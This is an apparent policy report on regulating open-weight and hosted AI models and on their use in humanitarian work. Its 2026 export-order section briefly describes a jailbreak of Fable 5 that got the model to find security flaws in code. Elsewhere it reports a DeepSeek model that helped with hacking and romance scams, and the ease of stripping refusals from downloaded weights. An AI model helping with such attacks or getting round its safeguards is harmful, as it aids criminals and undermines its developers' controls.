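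Model weights that are already public cannot be recovered the way stolen plutonium can, but governments can still control other things an attacker needs. Someone who gets instructions for a dangerous virus from an AI model also needs biological materials, equipment and practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to track dangerous materials and screen DNA orders. They present this as an alternative to non-proliferation, but it follows the same reasoning as nuclear safeguards, which also check physical things that are hard to get.

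## What governments have restricted and what followed

Governments have mostly not restricted published weights. The United States considered doing so in 2024 and decided against it. Its most drastic action was an export order in June 2026, which applied to two hosted models and took them offline worldwide. Meanwhile, Chinese companies continued to publish weights that anyone could download.

### Why the United States left published weights alone

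In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, recommended against restricting the weights of "dual-use foundation models", the government's term for large general models that could threaten security. It advised officials to monitor these models and be ready to act if the evidence of danger grew stronger.

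In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NTIA accepted that restrictions might make biological weapons harder to develop and slow down rival countries. But restrictions would also hinder safety research and could drive investment and talent abroad, and the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing. A rule based on model size could also miss harm that was already happening. People were making sexual images of children with image generators of under 10 billion parameters, too small to count as dual-use foundation models. Monitoring had drawbacks too, because the government would need expert staff and small companies would have to answer its questions.

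The first US rule on model weights came in January 2025, as part of a wider set of export controls called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to require a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including some trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Performing 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 H100 chips 100 days, based on the earlier calculation for 10^25.

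BIS exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models" (quoted in Gomes). It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model. This made sense, since a foreign buyer could download something as good, but it meant that every stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. The rule would still have given officials a say over where a company could store the weights of its strongest private models, so Gomes seems too harsh in calling it largely symbolic.

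BIS abandoned the rule before anyone could find out how well it worked. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind it and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS formally deleted the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the control was not being enforced, officials had no working rule for AI models when they became worried about a particular model in June 2026, and they had to improvise.

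### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

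The letter didn't explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic found that other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could find them too without a jailbreak.

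Anthropic distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which get some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which give access to a wide range of hacking skills. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

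Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But any programmer might make the request it described, so that request is a weak reason to withdraw a model from everyone.

The government relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that both models went back to the same kinds of users as before.

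The difference was that Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's security concerns. It had also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The government had gained early access to one company's models without passing a law. Competitors had made no such promises as part of the deal, and Anthropic's customers had no guarantee against another restriction.

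### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in it. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a fixed set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from any country. It also didn't identify any military use the models made possible.

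The bigger question is whether anything was exported. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But the technology has to be "released" to them, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights, code or design. BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

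The department could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can often work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules for foreigners inside the United States don't cover that version. If sharing it with them isn't an export even though engineers can often recover the source code, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot an export.

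Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor writing on the national security site Lawfare, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. He has also suggested that a model's individual answers might count as exports if they contained information needed to build another export-controlled item. But the Commerce Department's letter named the models, not their answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later.

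Export law fits best when a developer sends unpublished model weights abroad. The legal case for controlling users' questions to a model and its answers is much weaker, and the rules generally exempt anything already published.

### What customers and competitors did next

Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, according to a Lawfare article. The company advertised it as a model without borders that any business could download and run. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese laboratory, Sakana, promoted its new model as free from "the risk of export controls".

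The article treats all three announcements as responses to the order. That is believable for the marketing and perhaps for the exact dates, but a model with 750 billion parameters takes a long time to train. GLM-5.2 would almost certainly have come out that summer anyway, though the order gave foreign customers a new reason to want it.

American businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software lost the service too, even if all their staff were American. Greenberg Traurig advised American businesses to find every tool that might be sending requests to the suspended models, including tools that switched to the newest model automatically. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the industry as "kind of frozen in place" while it waited for a clearer policy. Saif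 Khan, speaking at the same event, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American ones, at least "on the margin".

Open models took a much larger share of the OpenRouter marketplace during 2026, but they were also getting cheaper and better, so the figures don't show how much of the growth the order caused. The order's benefits are just as hard to measure. Anthropic knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm, and while Fable 5 was offline, anyone who wanted a model for hacking could download GLM-5.2, which was weaker but which no government could withdraw.

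### The push to ban Chinese models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a day it overtook Fable 5 on a well-known ranking for website programming. Some American officials had already begun to see Chinese models as a security problem, and the Trump administration was soon reported to be considering a ban.

CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) argues for action on Chinese open-weight models. By mid-August, CAISI had published five reports on these models, finding that they had serious security weaknesses and a strong tendency to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. One DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online scams, including fake romances meant to get people to invest, while comparable American models refused almost all of them. The article also argues that cheap Chinese models are taking customers from American developers of open models.

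Another article in Lawfare makes an argument about dependence, comparing open weights to the cheap equipment that won Chinese companies telecommunications contracts twenty years ago. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its own network. The comparison is useful for countries that also buy Chinese chips, cloud services and support, but it fits the weights themselves less well because a customer can keep using them if relations with China break down.

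The accusation that Chinese companies had built their models by distilling American ones caused the most anger. American developers wanted the government to regulate distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that the companies that signed the open-weights letter rejected the charge that Kimi relied on stolen material. They pointed out that every major laboratory uses distillation, and they wanted narrow legal remedies against companies that obtain outputs unlawfully.

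Training a small model on a larger one's answers, known as distillation, is routine when a company owns both, but opening thousands of fake accounts to copy a competitor's model breaks that competitor's terms and may break the law. Even if Moonshot did this, a ban on using Kimi K3 in the United States wouldn't undo the copying. The American companies could do more to prevent copying by checking who their customers are and looking for suspicious patterns of questions, because distillation requires access to the hosted model.

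A ban would also mainly burden honest businesses, which was Amodei's objection. CNAS opposed a ban too, and wanted the government to test Chinese models, set standards for their use and restrict their developers' access to American chips and models. A general ban was still theoretical in November, when Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what one would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

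### A review that leaves out open weights

In August the US government drew up a framework for reviewing advanced models, which reportedly leaves out open-weight ones. One practical reason for the omission is that most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which an American review would struggle to reach. A review that delayed only American releases could also push users towards the Chinese models. Hedlin (2026) warns in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States will cede the open ecosystem to China unless it makes safer open-weight models a national priority. Open models also usually trail closed ones, so reviewers may already have examined an ability in a closed model by the time it appears in an open one.

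Still, a review before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies if a problem turns up later. If reviewers had already seen a similar hosted model, they would have tested it with filters and monitoring that downloaded copies lack. Exempting open-weight models would also encourage a company that expected trouble from the review to avoid it by publishing the weights.

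CAISI fills part of the gap by testing Chinese models once they are public. Its reports help a bank decide whether to use GLM-5.3 and help defenders know what to expect, but by then attackers have the model too. A narrower review could cover only American open-weight models that approach the leading hosted ones in hacking or biology. It would leave small developers alone and impose little burden while most American open models trail the hosted ones by months, but it would do nothing about Chinese models.

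### How the EU AI Act treats open models

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers open-weight models. It places duties on any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, with fewer duties for open-source models trained using less than a set amount of computing power.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
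|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

"Open source" has a looser meaning here than in the Open Source Initiative's definition. The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. It doesn't have to provide training code or a full description of the data. The MIT licence that Z.ai chose for GLM-5.2 would qualify, but a research-only licence wouldn't.

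The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model isn't dangerous. The Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model. A common estimate of training is:

operations = 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training text

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25, well above the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many it used, but Meta used almost that many in 2024, so K3 is probably above the threshold.

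Some of the duties are awkward for open weights. A hosting company can notice a serious incident in its logs, whereas a developer that has published its weights may learn of one only from the news. It has to do most of its risk reduction before release. The Act also does little about people who later remove a model's refusals. Under guidance the Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original computing power. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. (Anyone who then uses the model to commit a crime is still breaking the criminal law.)

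Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict or withdraw a model. These penalties are a serious threat to a company with European customers, but they matter less to a foreign laboratory that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe. Even then, European hosting companies would probably stop offering a model the Commission had ordered withdrawn.

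Separate restrictions on DeepSeek had the same limit. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to drop the company's app because it was illegally sending users' data to China. Italy's regulator stopped DeepSeek from handling Italians' data, and Australia barred the app from government devices. None of these measures affected people who ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, and the privacy concern didn't apply to them because their data stayed on those machines.

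### China's balance of openness and control

China's leaders want the influence that open models bring, but have begun to worry about what the models can do. On 7 July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Ten days later President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI secure. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, compares the ministry's plans to the American order against Anthropic.

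On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. They include using AI to write malicious code or find security flaws, the core technology of large language models, and the design of AI chips. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) explains how the draft treats different ways of supplying a model:

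- Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs without any export control.
- A company that installed a model on a foreign customer's machines might need a licence if this transferred restricted technology.
- Open-source exports, and models that Chinese companies ran in their own data centres abroad, could qualify for easier treatment, including automatic licences.
- Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.

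The United States had done almost the reverse in June, when it restricted the use of hosted models but not of published weights. China's approach keeps foreign customers connected to servers that Chinese companies control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while officials watch technology transfers more closely.

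In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interpreted the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. The exemption for public technology covers models that people can already download, but a new model isn't public until its developer releases it, so the developer may need a licence to do so. Even if licences are granted automatically at first, officials can easily withhold them later if they become dissatisfied.

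Open releases have continued so far. Exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies from 16 October, and public comments closed on 15 November. Between those dates, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which fits the government's concerns, although Moonshot may have had its own reasons. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that people have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, but open releases have continued.

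Closing its models would also hurt China diplomatically. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* lists several official promises to help developing countries build up their AI, and quotes a Chinese law professor who calls open weights a kind of "digital public good". A tiered system would let China keep publishing most models while withholding the most dangerous. But officials would need reliable tests to assign models to tiers, and CNAS points out that the effects of a mistake would spread worldwide as soon as the developer published the weights.

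### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The clearest is the period before the weights are published, when the developer has the only copy. Once the weights are public, governments can still put pressure on hosting companies and control the chips that the next model will need.

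The US rule that removed the old control on weights in November 2026 also restricted data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around export controls by using the chips remotely. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

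At 40% of their top speed, 760 H200s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule could slow a company that wants to train a leading model on rented chips. It can do little to restrict the use of a model that is already public. GLM-5.2 runs on eight H200s, about 1% of the limit, and the rule covers companies headquartered in China, which criminal gangs usually aren't.

The rule may make open weights harder to use for people with no connection to China. Because BIS feared smuggling, it also required licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. A university in Brazil can still download Kimi K3, but its supplier may have to wait for a licence to ship the machines needed to run it.

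### Whether weights are protected speech

American courts haven't settled whether publishing model weights is speech under the First Amendment. If it is, they would apply a much stricter test to a law that requires permission to publish weights than to a law that restricts chip shipments.

People who argue that the First Amendment protects publishing model weights usually start from the Bernstein ruling on encryption code. In comments to NTIA, the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that weights communicate information to a computer just as a compiled program does, so people have a protected interest in publishing them. Rozenshtein denies that there is a general right to distribute weights.

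Even if the courts sided with publishers, the government could still restrict some models. In Junger v. Daley (2000), an appeals court ruled that source code is protected speech, but accepted that judges should also consider what the code does. Under the test the court described, a restriction can stand if it serves an important public interest, isn't aimed at suppressing ideas and limits speech no more than necessary. A narrow rule for models that could help build biological weapons might pass that test, while a ban on every model from one country would be harder to defend.

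A ban on Chinese models could also conflict with Americans' constitutional right to receive information from abroad. The Supreme Court relied on that right in 1965 when it struck down limits on foreign communist mail. But in January 2025 it upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, largely because the app could collect data on some 170 million Americans. That reasoning would apply much more strongly to a chatbot hosted in China than to model weights running on an American company's own computers.

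Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests that lawmakers shouldn't wait for the courts and should build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Such protections could be useful even for hosted models, as the secret letter to Anthropic shows. The company had to withdraw two products within hours without knowing exactly what the government was worried about.

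## Open and hosted models in humanitarian work

Aid organisations hold the names and whereabouts of people whom a government or militia may be looking for, so they have a strong reason to keep data away from outside companies. But they also tend to be short of money, bandwidth and engineers, so until now they have mostly chosen the convenience of ready-made chatbots.

### What aid workers use AI for

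In January 2026 the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers, and the non-profit Data Friendly Space collected 1,729 survey responses, over 80% of them from the Global South. *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that 75% of respondents used AI daily or weekly and 30% used custom-built AI agents, but only 23% had a formal AI policy at work. Staff of local organisations were the heaviest daily users, yet only 13% of those organisations had a policy, compared with 39% of UN agencies. Respondents to an AI survey are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, so actual use may be somewhat lower.

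Much of this use is office work. Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, in *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*, describe staff at CARE International UK using ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, both hosted tools, to edit e-mails, check spreadsheets and review project reports. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, expect commercial hosted tools to remain the default because they are quick, cheap and already built into other software.

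In more ambitious projects, UN agencies are testing remote-controlled trucks for dangerous areas and phone data that could reveal mass displacement, according to Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026). Mandefro (2026), in *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact*, reviewed 11 projects for NetHope, which helps aid organisations with technology. The charity GiveDirectly used flood forecasts with 83% accuracy to decide when to send people money before a disaster. A tool from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team helped mappers identify buildings 80% faster. The organisations reported these results themselves. The debate over open-weight language models has little bearing on such tools, because tasks like mapping buildings don't require a frontier chatbot.

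### Running a model or paying for a hosted one

For work with text, an aid organisation can run an open-weight model itself or pay for a hosted one:

| | Model the organisation runs | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Stays on machines the organisation has to secure | Goes to the provider, which may store it |
| Poor connectivity | Works offline after the download | Needs a connection for every request |
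| Cost | Mostly fixed: hardware, power and staff | Mostly per request, so low for light use |
| Local languages | The organisation can retrain it, if it has enough text | Often good in major languages, uneven in others |
| Accuracy | Usually limited by the size of model the hardware can hold | Includes the strongest models available |
| Upkeep | The organisation installs updates and repairs faults | The provider does this, but may change or retire the model |

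Local and hosted models differ less in the connectivity they need than they seem to. A small model of 4.8 GB takes nearly 11 hours to download at 1 megabit per second, but a good laptop can then run it offline. A hosted chatbot always needs a connection, but it can work over a slow one because a typed question and its answer take up only a few kilobytes. Lack of electricity may be a bigger obstacle to running a model locally. One respondent to the January survey, from an organisation in Cameroon, described rural areas where power is still a luxury.

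Edwards and colleagues cite an estimate that open models reach 90% of the performance of closed ones and cost 87% less per token, though they note that this saving excludes infrastructure costs. An average is also a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job, such as interpreting a Somali speaker's account of an assault.

Language problems affect hosted models too. Mandefro reports that Signpost, an information service for displaced people, struggled to get good answers in Farsi and Somali. An organisation can look for such problems by asking the same questions in each language. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes a test of this kind, which gave the same 30 scenarios in English and Farsi to the hosted models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight Mistral Small.

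### Meditron and UlizaLlama

Organisations that have a model's weights can also train it on material its developer neglected. In November 2023 researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, released Meditron, a medical version of Meta's Llama 2, in sizes of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. They made it by training Llama 2 further on about 48 billion tokens of medical text, mostly research papers.

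Meditron's developers tested it on medical exam questions and questions about research abstracts. The larger version beat GPT-3.5 and came within 5% of GPT-4 and within 10% of Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. These were strong results for a downloadable model in 2023, but exam questions include the relevant facts, which a patient may forget to mention. The developers advised against medical use without further testing, including randomised trials.

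The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) collaborated on Meditron but didn't build it. The ICRC's clinical guidelines were among the training texts and were useful because they cover care in places with few staff and little equipment. But guidelines from all sources made up less than 1% of the training text, which was mostly published medical research. EPFL has since repeated the training with newer Llama models. Other organisations can do the same with their own guidelines, and this may prove more valuable than the original model.

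UlizaLlama came from an organisation that already had users. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, runs PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. Women send in questions, often in Swahili or a mixture of Swahili and English, and a helpdesk answers them. In 2023 Jacaranda took the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained it further on Swahili text, taught it to follow instructions and published the weights. ("Uliza" is Swahili for "ask".)

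Jacaranda also adapted the tokenizer. A tokenizer designed mainly for English breaks Swahili words into many fragments, so the same message takes more computation and fills more of the model's memory. Jacaranda then fine-tuned a version to draft replies for its maternal health helpdesk, and later added other African languages, including Hausa and Yoruba. A customer of a hosted model might be able to buy fine-tuning but couldn't change the tokenizer.

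There is less evidence on whether UlizaLlama improves care. A randomised trial of the PROMPTS messaging service in 40 Kenyan health facilities found small improvements in women's knowledge and preparation for birth. But the trial began in 2022, before UlizaLlama existed, so it can't show what the model adds to the service.

### Finding and answering from ACCORD's documents

ACCORD, a department of the Austrian Red Cross, collects information about asylum seekers' countries of origin and publishes it in a database, ecoi.net. Officials and lawyers use such information in asylum cases. ACCORD uses a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT to draft short summaries in English and German. Staff check every draft and have caught plausible but false details.

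In 2026 Edwards and colleagues, three master's students at the London School of Economics (LSE), recommended that ACCORD run its own system for sensitive material. They chose a design called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search has just found. Such a system typically works as follows:

1. Software cuts each document into short passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
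3. A database on ACCORD's own machines stores the vectors and the passages.
4. When a researcher asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the database returns the passages with the most similar vectors.
5. A language model such as Llama or Mistral receives the question and those passages, and writes an answer based on them.
6. A member of staff checks the answer against the original documents.

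A common measure of how similar two vectors are is:

similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers ÷ (length of first vector × length of second vector)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the embedding model gives "at-risk groups" the vector (0.8, 0.6), "vulnerable groups" (0.6, 0.8) and "road repairs" (0.6, −0.8). Each has a length of 1. The similarity between the first two is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, while the similarity between "at-risk groups" and "road repairs" is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A search for "at-risk groups" therefore finds a passage about vulnerable groups even if the passage doesn't contain the words "at risk".

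Edwards and colleagues also suggest a smaller model to label routine documents. Staff could replace any of these parts separately. They could update the system's information by adding and deleting documents, without retraining anything, which is useful when a ceasefire collapses overnight.

The answers can still be wrong, because the search may miss the most important passage or return an old one, and the language model may misread what it receives. An asylum seeker could be denied protection because of a false detail, so the last step matters as much as the others. The students based their proposal on interviews and published research but didn't test it on ACCORD's documents, so its accuracy there is unknown.

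Retrieval also works with hosted models. The reason to use open weights here is to keep custody of the data, and how much that matters depends on how sensitive the data are. The documents on ecoi.net are already public, and Edwards and colleagues accept hosted models for public material. A researcher's question may be more sensitive than the documents, because a village, a religion and a date of arrest can be enough to identify someone.

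### The International Rescue Committee's assistants

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, uses AI in 20 projects, according to its *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis*. Companies that sell hosted models support some of this work. The IRC announced a partnership with OpenAI on aprendIA, a chatbot for education in crises (International Rescue Committee, 2024), and its other supporters include Google's philanthropic arm and Anthropic.

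Signpost, the IRC's information service, has reached more than 20 million people since 2015. Most of that growth doesn't depend on AI, because the service long predates its AI assistant. In *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, Annan (2026), who leads research at the IRC, describes its six-month test of the assistant in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Staff judged whether the assistant's answers were safe, centred on the client and suitable for people who had been through trauma. The share of answers that passed rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster.

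The IRC decided that a 77% pass rate was too low for the assistant to work alone, so a person reviewed every answer and the most sensitive questions never went to the model. At that rate, 230 out of 1,000 answers would fail. If reviewers caught 95% of the failures, about 12 would still reach people who might act on them. Reviewers may catch fewer if they have learned to trust a fast assistant.

Teachers use aprendIA through WhatsApp, on phones they already own. In north-east Nigeria, the number of teachers using it grew from about 400 to 4,700, and the International Rescue Committee expected more than 22,000 by the end of 2026. Annan says it is on track to reach nearly a million children by then, at an estimated $0.20 per child. The two forecasts imply about 45 children per teacher, so "reach" seems to mean having a teacher who uses the chatbot. This is a sensible measure of scale, but it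 doesn't show that the children learned more.

A hosted model makes sense for aprendIA because a teacher's question about managing a noisy class is rarely dangerous if it leaks, and few of the teachers will own a computer that can run a good model.

### Two studies of Penda Health's clinics

The strongest evidence on a hosted model comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinics have laboratories, pharmacies and electronic records. Conditions in emergency relief are usually much worse, so success at Penda wouldn't guarantee success in a refugee camp.

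Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then do a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as they finish each part of the record. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks optional advice. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who has to read it but can overrule it.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had it reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. This implies that, without the tool,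 about a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error.

The reviewing doctors saw only the written record, though, and a tool that prompts people to write better notes can make their care look better than it was. OpenAI also funded the study, chose the reviewers and helped with the analysis. When Penda telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

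A later trial directly measured patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but the plausible range was 13 fewer to one more failure per 1,000 patients with the tool.

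The trial therefore rules out a large short-term benefit in these clinics but not a small one. Reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group. Only about one patient in 50 experienced treatment failure, so better decisions could do little to change the main result. Penda also checks its clinicians' work more closely than many clinics do, so the tool might help more elsewhere.

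Experts also examined 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They attributed no serious harm to the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

Using GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient. At Penda's 1,000 or so visits a day, that is roughly $1,200 a month, far below the $15,000 for the server in the earlier break-even calculation. A smaller open-weight model on cheaper hardware might narrow the gap. Neither figure includes the cost of the engineers who built the tool or the managers who persuaded people to use it.

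Penda designed AI Consult so that it could switch to another model, including an open-weight one. The two studies provide evidence about this sort of tool, but neither compared hosted and open-weight models, so they don't show whether hosting has advantages. Penda would need to test a replacement carefully, because clinicians would learn to ignore red warnings if the model gave too many.

### The Red Cross breach

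Penda's tool did not send patients' identifying details to GPT-4o. Edwards and colleagues prefer to keep sensitive data in-house, and claim that with a model on ACCORD's own premises "there is no risk of GDPR leakage", meaning a leak that breaches EU data protection law. The wider Red Cross movement's experience shows that this claim is too optimistic.

In November 2021 attackers broke into ICRC servers that held records of more than 515,000 people. Many had lost contact with their families through war, disaster or migration, and others were in detention. The records came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. The ICRC discovered the attack in January 2022, after the intruders had been inside for 70 days.

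According to the ICRC, the attackers used a known flaw in a password management system, for which the ICRC hadn't installed the available fix in time. Encryption didn't protect the data because the attackers could pose as legitimate users. A Swiss contractor housed the servers, but no AI provider was involved, and the ICRC hadn't given the records to a technology company to analyse.

Self-hosting a model keeps the records away from AI providers. Intruders can still attack the organisation, and a retrieval system could help them by gathering scattered files in one place and letting them search by meaning. The vectors used for this search need protection too, because researchers have shown that they can often reconstruct much of a text from its vectors.

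The choice between a hosted and a local model depends partly on who is better at security. A large provider probably installs updates faster than a charity with one technician. The charity may still be right to avoid the provider if it fears that a government will demand the records, since good security does not protect them from a court order. Whichever model it uses, the charity can reduce the damage from a breach by collecting less information, deleting it sooner and removing names before analysis. However, removing names does little to protect detailed testimony, and a well-maintained local model has its clearest advantage with this kind of material.

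### What free software costs

Maintenance might have prevented the Red Cross breach, and it is also the main hidden cost of free software. KoboToolbox, which Vinck and Pham founded, is an open-source program for collecting survey data. Tens of thousands of organisations use it, partly because it replaces paper forms and works offline. It isn't an AI model, but it faced many of the same practical problems.

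Vinck and Pham say that KoboToolbox needed more than free and open software to be trustworthy. Someone had to maintain it, write documentation, train users, help them when things went wrong and decide who controlled the data. Kobo also runs servers for organisations that don't want to install the software themselves. A similar non-profit could host open-weight models so that small charities wouldn't need their own hardware, though they would have to trust the host with their data.

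Mandefro concludes that open source shifts costs more than it removes them. For a charity with little money, maintaining and coordinating free tools can cost at least as much as a commercial licence. The Norwegian Refugee Council nevertheless chose to host its own chatbot for internal documents, to protect its data and avoid depending on one supplier. The ICRC had more trouble with POMELO, a tool that estimates where people live. It couldn't keep enough machine-learning specialists on staff and had to hire contractors.

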